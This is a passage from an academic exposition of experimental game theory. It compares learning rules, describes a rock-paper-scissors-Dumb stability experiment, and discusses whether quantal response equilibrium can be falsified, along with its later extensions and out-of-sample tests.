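The best-known example comes from Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, who concluded in 1998 that equilibrium predicts very badly in some games with a mixed solution. In the simplest version of their reinforcement model, players keep a running total of what each action has earned them and choose in proportion to the totals:

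Probability of Up = (total earned with Up) / (total earned with Up + total earned with Down)

In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) compared this rule with three others on the Bonn data. One of them, impulse-matching learning, has the same form but adds up impulses instead of earnings. After every round, the action that was better in that round receives an impulse, whether or not the player chose it. The impulse equals that action's advantage over the other, with losses again counted twice.

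The two rules can predict opposite changes in behaviour. Suppose a row player in Game 1 has just chosen Down against Left. Reinforcement adds the 9 points earned to the total for Down, which makes Down more likely next time. Impulse matching adds 0.5 to the total for Up, because Up would have earned more.

If play under impulse matching converges, it converges to impulse balance equilibrium. Over many rounds of Game 1, the row player's impulses towards Up accumulate in proportion to 0.5q and those towards Down in proportion to 9.5(1 − q). The row player chooses Up and Down in proportion to these totals, so the odds of Up are one-nineteenth of the odds of Left, which is the first balance condition. The second follows from the column player's impulses in the same way.

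In another rule, action-sampling learning, players choose the best reply to a random sample of their opponents' past choices. In the last, self-tuning experience-weighted attraction, players score each action by the payoffs it has earned, plus half the payoffs it would have earned when they chose the other action. They discount old experience more heavily when opponents seem to have changed their behaviour, and then choose by the logit rule.

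Chmura and colleagues tested the rules in two ways. They first simulated groups of eight players who learned from one another for 200 rounds, and compared the overall frequencies with those of the real groups. They then used each rule to predict a real student's next choice from the history up to that round.

In simulations, impulse matching and action sampling came closest to the observed frequencies, while reinforcement and the attraction model were relatively far off. But the attraction model best predicted individual choices, followed by impulse matching. Only those two predicted individual choices better than a forecast that ignored the student's history and used the game's average frequencies, which suggests that the other rules don't capture how people change over time.

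A rule that slightly misjudges each response can do well in a test where the experimenter keeps correcting it with real data, but in a simulation its errors compound. Payoff sampling has the opposite problem. Its equilibrium described the group averages well, but a learning rule based on it predicted individual choices less accurately than coin tosses or the assumption that everyone would repeat their last choice. So a good fit to average frequencies is poor evidence that people reason as the model describes.

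### A game that should never settle

In some games, learning models predict that play will never reach the mixed equilibrium at all. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, tested this with rock-paper-scissors and a fourth action, which they called Dumb. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, in experimental francs:

| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Dumb |
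|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | tie | 0 | win | 20 |
| Paper | win | tie | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | win | tie | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A tie pays 90 and a win 120 in the "unstable" game, compared with 60 and 150 in the "stable" game. Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each of the other actions one-sixth of the time. Dumb then earns half of 90, or 45. Rock also earns 45, calculated as (90 + 0 + 120)/6 + 20/2 in the unstable game and (60 + 0 + 150)/6 + 20/2 in the stable one.

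The two games differ in what happens after a disturbance. If Rock becomes too common, players shift to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock. In the stable game, a win adds more to the payoff from a tie than a loss takes away, and these swings die out. In the unstable game, a win adds only 30 and a loss takes away 90, and the swings grow. Players who respond to recent play should then cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors forever. They should rarely choose Dumb, because whichever action is currently winning pays more. The average of this cycle is the "TASP" of the title, short for the time average of the Shapley polygon. The polygon is named after Lloyd Shapley, who first found a game in which learning fails to converge.

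The theories therefore predict different shares of Dumb. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in both games. Logit quantal response predicts between 25% and 50%, with the same share in both games for a given λ and a share closer to 50% when the stakes are higher. Learning theory predicts a much lower share in the unstable game, and that higher stakes will lower it further there but raise it in the stable game.

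Cason and colleagues ran three sessions of each game with 100 francs worth $5 and three with 100 francs worth $2. In each session, 12 students changed partners at random for 80 rounds. They also stated their beliefs about the partner's choice before every round, and afterwards saw how all twelve had played. (A tornado warning cut one session short at 70 rounds.)

| Game and stakes | Dumb, all rounds | Dumb, last 5 rounds | Estimated long-run share |
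|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 26% | 36% | 26% |
| Unstable, low | 37% | 44% | 40% |
| Stable, high | 38% | 43% | 44% |
| Stable, low | 42% | 43% | 53% |

As learning theory predicts, the unstable game with high stakes is the only treatment whose estimated long-run share differs significantly from 50%. The difference between the two games was also significant at high stakes (p = 0.028, one-sided) but not at low stakes. With a single λ, quantal response can't explain a difference between the games, and higher stakes did not bring play closer to Nash equilibrium in either game.

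However, the share of Dumb rose over time in every treatment, when it should have fallen towards zero in the unstable game. The long-run estimate of 26% is also hard to believe, since the students were already choosing Dumb more often than that by the end. The significance test deserves some caution too, because the 72 students played in only six sessions, and everyone in a session was reacting to the same people.

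To see whether play would settle, Cason and colleagues ran six more high-stakes sessions of 160 rounds, four with the unstable game and two with the stable one. In the second half of the unstable sessions, the share of Dumb levelled off between 33% and 40%. The estimated long-run shares were 32% in the unstable game and 56% in the stable one, again a significant difference (p = 0.035). Stability seems to matter, although play in the unstable game stayed closer to the Nash prediction of 50% than to the learning prediction of zero.

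The students' stated beliefs are further evidence that they behaved differently in the unstable game. In the other three treatments, beliefs changed 20% to 27% less from round to round in the second half than in the first. In the unstable game with high stakes, they changed only 2% less, as if players were still adjusting to one another.

But the learning model's success is hard to reconcile with the estimates of λ. Under the model, play should fail to settle only if players are precise enough, with a λ above about 0.17 per franc. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.07, so the theory predicts convergence in both games. They did not rise systematically when the stakes were two and a half times higher. Twenty of the 144 students could not be distinguished from people choosing all four actions at random.

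The fitted model also gave almost no weight to payoffs that players had missed, which points towards simple reinforcement. Earlier research on larger constant-sum games had also found little evidence that players choose noisy best replies to the frequencies they have observed. Yet when Cason and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning in their two games, it produced about the same share of Dumb in both, 30% to 35%. They suggest that the students may not have noticed the payoff differences because these were not prominent enough, or that real learning follows rules that none of these models captures.

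## Can the quantal response model be proved wrong?

Most tests of quantal response equilibrium assume logit noise. McKelvey and Palfrey's more general definition requires the random shocks to players' payoffs to average zero, but does not specify the shape of their distribution.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that this freedom lets the model fit any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as players use every action at least occasionally. There are always shocks that make those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. An early draft circulated in 2003, when the model's reputation was high. One survey from the period argued that the model "should replace Nash as the static benchmark".

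### Rigging the noise

The logit model assumes that the shocks to a player's different actions are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. The theorem holds if a researcher drops either assumption and keeps the other.

Ochs's game with X at 9 provides an example. Suppose, absurdly, that row players chose Up 5% of the time and column players chose Left 90% of the time. Up would earn the row player 8.1 on average and Down only 0.1, so the row players would be avoiding a huge advantage. To rationalise this, leave Up's payoff alone and give Down the following shock:

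+9 with probability 95%

−171 with probability 5%

The shock averages zero, because 0.95 × 9 = 0.05 × 171. But 95% of the time it makes Down look worth 9.1, which is more than 8.1, so the row player chooses Down.

The column player is easier. With Up at 5%, Left earns 0.95 and Right 0.05. If Right's shock is +9 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise, the column player chooses Left 90% of the time. Each player's frequencies are now a correct response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. (Haile and colleagues also show that smooth distributions can replace these two-point shocks.)

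Requiring the shocks to have identical distributions doesn't help if they can depend on each other. Imagine a wheel numbered from −100 to 100. A spin gives Up's shock, and the point 10 further round the wheel gives Down's. Each shock is equally likely to be any number on the wheel. In 95% of spins, Down's shock is 10 higher than Up's, which is enough to overcome Up's advantage of 8. In the other 5%, moving 10 further goes past 100 and continues from −100, so Down's shock is 190 lower than Up's.

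Errors like these are implausible, but the theorem still matters. If researchers may choose the noise freely, a perfect fit to one game is no evidence for the model, however many rounds the subjects played. A good fit is informative only to the extent that the assumptions about noise ruled out other results.

By that standard, some of the logit model's successes do count. In rounds 33 to 48 of Ochs's X = 4 game, a single λ matched two frequencies almost exactly, and most pairs of frequencies are not on the logit path. But the logit form is not always so restrictive. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game of McKelvey and Palfrey's in which the model predicts that each player almost never uses one of the actions, except at very high noise. Only one frequency is then left to match, and some λ will match nearly any value that gives the Nash action at least half of the remaining choices.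 Haile and colleagues recommend working out which results a model allows in a particular game before judging how well it fits.

### Noise that favours better actions

Goeree and colleagues responded to the early draft by restricting how players' choices depend on payoffs, without choosing a particular formula. Their regular quantal response equilibrium requires four conditions. Players choose every action with positive probability, and those probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change. If one action's expected payoff rises while the others stay fixed, players choose it more often. Players also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

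The last condition excludes the rigged shocks and is enough to narrow the predictions for Ochs's game. The argument that ruled out p below 0.5 for logit players relies only on this condition, so it still holds. When X is 9, a q below 0.1 would make Down the better action and push p below 0.5, so q must be at least 0.1. Because p is at least 0.5, Left is never the better action for the column player, so q is at most 0.5.

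The model therefore allows any p from 0.5 to 1 combined with any q from 0.1 to 0.5. That is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all possible pairs. The same reasoning gives the limits for similar games:

| Game | Up (or Top) allowed | Left allowed | Share of all pairs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 | 50–100% | 20–50% | 15% | 54%, 34% |
| Ochs, X = 9 | 50–100% | 10–50% | 20% | 60%, 26% |
| Game A | 50–100% | 10–50% | 20% | 64.3%, 24.1% |
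| Game B | 50–100% | 10–50% | 20% | 63%, 24.5% |
| Game C | 50–100% | 10–50% | 20% | 59%, 25.5% |
| Game D | 50–100% | 20–50% | 15% | 55%, 32.5% |
| Goeree and Holt, high payoff | 50–100% | 12.5–50% | 19% | 96%, 16% |
| Goeree and Holt, low payoff | 0–50% | 50–91% | 20% | 8%, 80% |

All eight observed pairs are inside the limits, including those from Goeree and Holt's single-play games, which no single logit λ can match. Goeree and colleagues show that the regular model allows far more pairs because, in games like these, any pair inside the limits is a logit equilibrium if the two roles can have different amounts of noise, as they seemed to in Game A.

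Eight out of eight would be very unlikely if the pairs fell at random. But other theories predict pairs in the same regions. Impulse balance, for instance, predicts pairs well inside the limits for all four Caltech games, without assuming that players respond to expected payoffs. The table is therefore good evidence against coin-tossing and against exact Nash play, but weak evidence that quantal response is the right explanation.

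Game 4, which has safe and risky actions, is a stricter test. If players care only about average payoffs, the four conditions allow just 3% of all pairs. The observed pair, with Left at 65%, is not among them, so the regular model fails here.

Assuming risk aversion changes which pairs the model allows and makes it consistent with the data. With r at 0.44, the allowed region covers about 11% of all pairs and includes the observed one. Any test of quantal response also tests the assumptions about what players want, so when the predictions fail, a researcher has to decide which to reject. Here, the subjects' separate choices between lotteries gave an independent reason to reject risk neutrality.

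The rule that better actions are more common is also a stronger assumption when players have three or more actions. Suppose three actions earn 1, 2 and 3, and players perceive these payoffs with normally distributed noise, which has a variance of 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the others. The first action then looks best about a quarter of the time and the second almost never, although the second earns more. Goeree and colleagues, who give this example, knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

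### Comparing several games

A different way round the theorem is to let the noise have any shape but require it to stay the same when the payoffs change. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built a statistical test on this idea. For any two games with the same actions, the model then requires:

Sum over actions of (change in expected payoff × change in choice frequency) ≥ 0

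With two actions, this means only that a player can't choose an action less often when its payoff advantage over the other grows. With three or more, choice frequencies must on balance move in the same direction as payoffs. The full test also checks longer chains of games, which can reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in any pair of games.

Ninety-six students at the University of California, Irvine, played four variants of O'Neill's game with three cards: a 1, a 2 and a joker. The variants differed only in the row player's payoffs. Partners changed every round, and each student played both roles. In two sessions the students played two of the variants for 20 rounds each, and in the third they played all four for 10 rounds each.

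Melo and colleagues list the average frequencies, from which the row players' expected payoffs follow. These are the figures for the third and fourth variants:

| Row player's card | Expected payoff, third | Expected payoff, fourth | Chosen, third | Chosen, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Joker | 18.4 | 17.3 | 19.6% | 30.7% |

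The payoff to the 1 fell the most, yet row players chose it more often. The payoff to the 2 held steady and the 2 became the best card by a clear margin, but row players chose it less than half as often as before. The sum is about −0.39, but the model requires it to be zero or more.

The row players seem to have made the familiar mistake of assuming that their opponents played all three cards equally often. In all four variants, their most common card was a best reply to such an opponent. In the fourth, that card was the 1, which does best when the opponent shows the 2, but the column players showed the 2 only 15% of the time.

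For the pooled data, the test statistic was 68.2, far above the 5% critical value of 30.0, so Melo and colleagues rejected the model. Only the row players' frequencies violated any of the inequalities. Allowing for risk aversion did not change these conclusions.

Pooling assumes that everyone has the same noise, so they also tested each student separately, using the student's own play in the other role as a proxy for what the student expected of opponents. They rejected the model for 29 of the 96 students at the 5% level, 37 at the 10% level and 41 at the 20% level. If the model were true for everybody, chance would produce about 5, 10 and 19 rejections. When they used the actual opponents' frequencies instead, rejections at the 5% level fell to 7 in the row role and 16 in the column role.

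The test therefore did not reject the model for more than half the students, but this is weak evidence for the model because each student made only about 40 choices, divided between two roles and at least two variants. In simulations, the test reliably detected violations in samples of 1,000 rounds or more, but we can infer little from this about its power with 40. The individual results do suggest that the model failed on the pooled data partly because pooling treats different people as if they were the same, as McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had found with the logit model.

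### Noise in what players believe

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players' choices are noisy but their beliefs are correct. In Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, players always choose the best reply to what they believe, but their beliefs vary around the truth. Friedman and Ward point out that in games like Ochs's, this model allows exactly the same pairs of frequencies as regular quantal response, so researchers can't distinguish the two models from choices alone.

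Allowing both kinds of noise greatly weakens the predictions. In the X = 80 game, which has the same equilibrium as Ochs's X = 4 game, the share of pairs allowed rises from 15% to 51%. Players whose median belief is correct will be on the correct side of the truth about half the time, and will then choose the better action more than half the time, so the better action is guaranteed only more than a quarter of the choices.

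This is why Friedman and Ward asked for beliefs as well as actions. In the first part of their experiment, before anyone stated a belief, the frequencies in five of the six games were inside the narrower limits or within about a percentage point of them. In the sixth game, with X = 40, regular quantal response requires at least 50% Up and between 33% and 50% Left, but subjects chose Up 42% of the time and Left 25%. The model with both kinds of noise could accommodate all six games.

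That broader model failed a tougher test based on subjects' stated beliefs. Subjects met two of its four requirements. They chose an action more often when their stated beliefs made it more attractive, and their beliefs shifted in the right direction from game to game. But they violated the other two requirements. Row players undervalued large payoffs, so at some beliefs they chose the worse action more often than the better one. The median of the column players' exaggerated beliefs was also wrong.

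Friedman and Ward also calculated what subjects would have chosen with noise only in their choices or only in their beliefs. Neither calculation came close to the actual choices. Noise in choices mattered more for row players and noise in beliefs mattered more for column players, so a model with only one kind of noise will misdescribe some players.

Stating beliefs changed the row players' behaviour. In the second part, the share of Up fell from 50% to 38% at X = 80 and rose from 40% to 61% at X = 5, which reversed the own-payoff effect. Players who had just written down that Left was unlikely apparently gave that belief more weight than players who had not, so the second part may not describe how people play when nobody asks for their beliefs.

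### What extra parameters buy

Other researchers have kept the logit formula and added to it. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* starts from the difficulty of fitting Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games with one λ. It adds a bonus to the payoff of any action that stands out, and players then choose by the logit rule. An action stands out if its worst regret, the most a player could regret having chosen it, is no more than the average.

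In the high-payoff game, a row player who chooses Top can miss out on at most 40 cents, while one who chooses Bottom can miss out on up to 280, so Top gets the bonus. In the low-payoff game, Bottom gets it. The most the column player can miss out on is the same for both actions, so the bonus has no effect there.

| | Top, high payoff | Left, high payoff | Top, low payoff | Left, low payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
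| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |
| Logit, one λ | 79% | 19% | 35% | 68% |
| One λ and one bonus | 95% | 18% | 7.5% | 81% |

The improvement is large for one extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each parameter (lower is better), falls from 89.3 to 73.4. Letting the bonus differ between the games raises it to 75.4, so a second bonus doesn't improve the fit enough to justify another parameter.

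The estimated bonus is 55 cents, while Top's real advantage in the high-payoff game was only 11 cents. Most of what the model predicts about row players therefore comes from the bonus rather than their response to expected payoffs. In a single game, λ can be chosen to match the column players' frequency and the bonus to match the row players', so the model can be tested only when the same two values have to fit more than one game.

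*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* goes further and drops the assumption that the two players choose independently. Its model predicts how often each pair of choices occurs. It picks the most even distribution in which neither player could gain more than a certain amount by switching away from an action. The parameters are these limits on gains, called slacks. There can be one slack for both players, one for each player, or one for each action of each player.

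The table gives the average error for Selten and Chmura's twelve games, measured by how much log-likelihood per round a model loses compared with the observed frequencies themselves:

| Model | Parameters fitted to each game | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Logit quantal response | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

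The headline result is a 57% reduction in error, from 0.0093 to 0.0040. However, a two-by-two game has four outcomes whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the best version uses four parameters to explain only three independent numbers. It still doesn't fit perfectly, because the slacks can't produce every distribution. It is fairer to compare the two models with one parameter each, where the reduction is about 23%.

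The meaning of the correlation is also unclear. Selten and Chmura's subjects changed partners at random and had no way to coordinate, but averaging over groups can create a correlation even if every choice was independent. If Up and Left are both common in one group and both rare in another, they will tend to occur together in the combined data. The researchers built artificial data by combining people's frequencies with those of language models as if the two were independent. On these data, logit fit better on average, with an error of 0.089 against 0.100.

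The problem established by the original theorem recurs in newer generalisations. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, suppose that players don't know how the shocks to different actions move together and assume the most favourable combination. With no limits on what players may believe about the shocks, the model can reproduce any behaviour. It becomes testable once the researcher fixes the distribution of each action's own shock.

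### Predicting games the model has not seen

Overfitting means adjusting a model to accidents of one data set that won't recur in the next. The direct way to check for it is to estimate the parameters from some games and use the same values to predict play in others. A flexible model has no advantage in such a test, and often does worse.

Few of the papers on mixed equilibria report such a test. The researchers calculated all the error figures for correlated quantal response from the same data they used to choose the slacks. For other kinds of games, Haile and colleagues cite one study in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs. They also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution in auctions, and a comparison across several games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly.

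The published frequencies are enough to run a simple version of the test. Take each model's parameters from Game A alone and use them to predict Games B, C and D, and then Game 4, which came from a different experiment. For noise with risk aversion, matching Game A exactly requires a λ of 4.0 per dime and an r of 0.40. The log-likelihoods are:

| Model | Parameters taken from Game A | Games B, C and D | Game 4 |
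|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and risk aversion | 2 | −3,763 | −459 |
| Noisy Nash | 1 | −3,808 | −477 |
| Impulse balance | 0 | −3,877 | −456 |
| Noise only (logit) | 1 | −4,000 | −480 |
| Nash | 0 | −4,055 | −480 |
| Coin tosses | 0 | −4,160 | −471 |
| Perfect match | | −3,744 | −455 |

Logit noise alone predicts the Caltech games only slightly better than Nash equilibrium does, and it predicts Game 4 worse than assuming 50-50 choices does. Adding risk aversion brings the predictions close to the best possible score in both columns. For Game 4, the model then predicts 41% Up and 63% Left, against the observed 47% and 65%. This suggests the risk-aversion parameter captured more than chance patterns in the Game A data. The Caltech games are a fairly weak test, though, because some of the same students played both Game A and one of the games being predicted.

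Impulse balance has no parameters to carry over. It does slightly better still in Game 4 but much worse in the Caltech games.

The focal model passes one test of this kind and fails another. The λ and bonus that exactly match the high-payoff game predict 6% Top and 83% Left in the low-payoff game, close to the observed 8% and 80%. The model fails in Game A, where the regret rule gives the bonus to Up. Row players chose Up less often than the column players' λ implies, so the model can match the data only if Down gets the bonus.

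Noise with risk aversion has the reverse problem. With the values from Game A, it predicts the column players in Goeree and Holt's two games very well, at 19% and 79% Left against the observed 16% and 80%. But it predicts that the row players will choose Top 65% and 36% of the time, and the subjects, who played only once, chose it 96% and 8% of the time.
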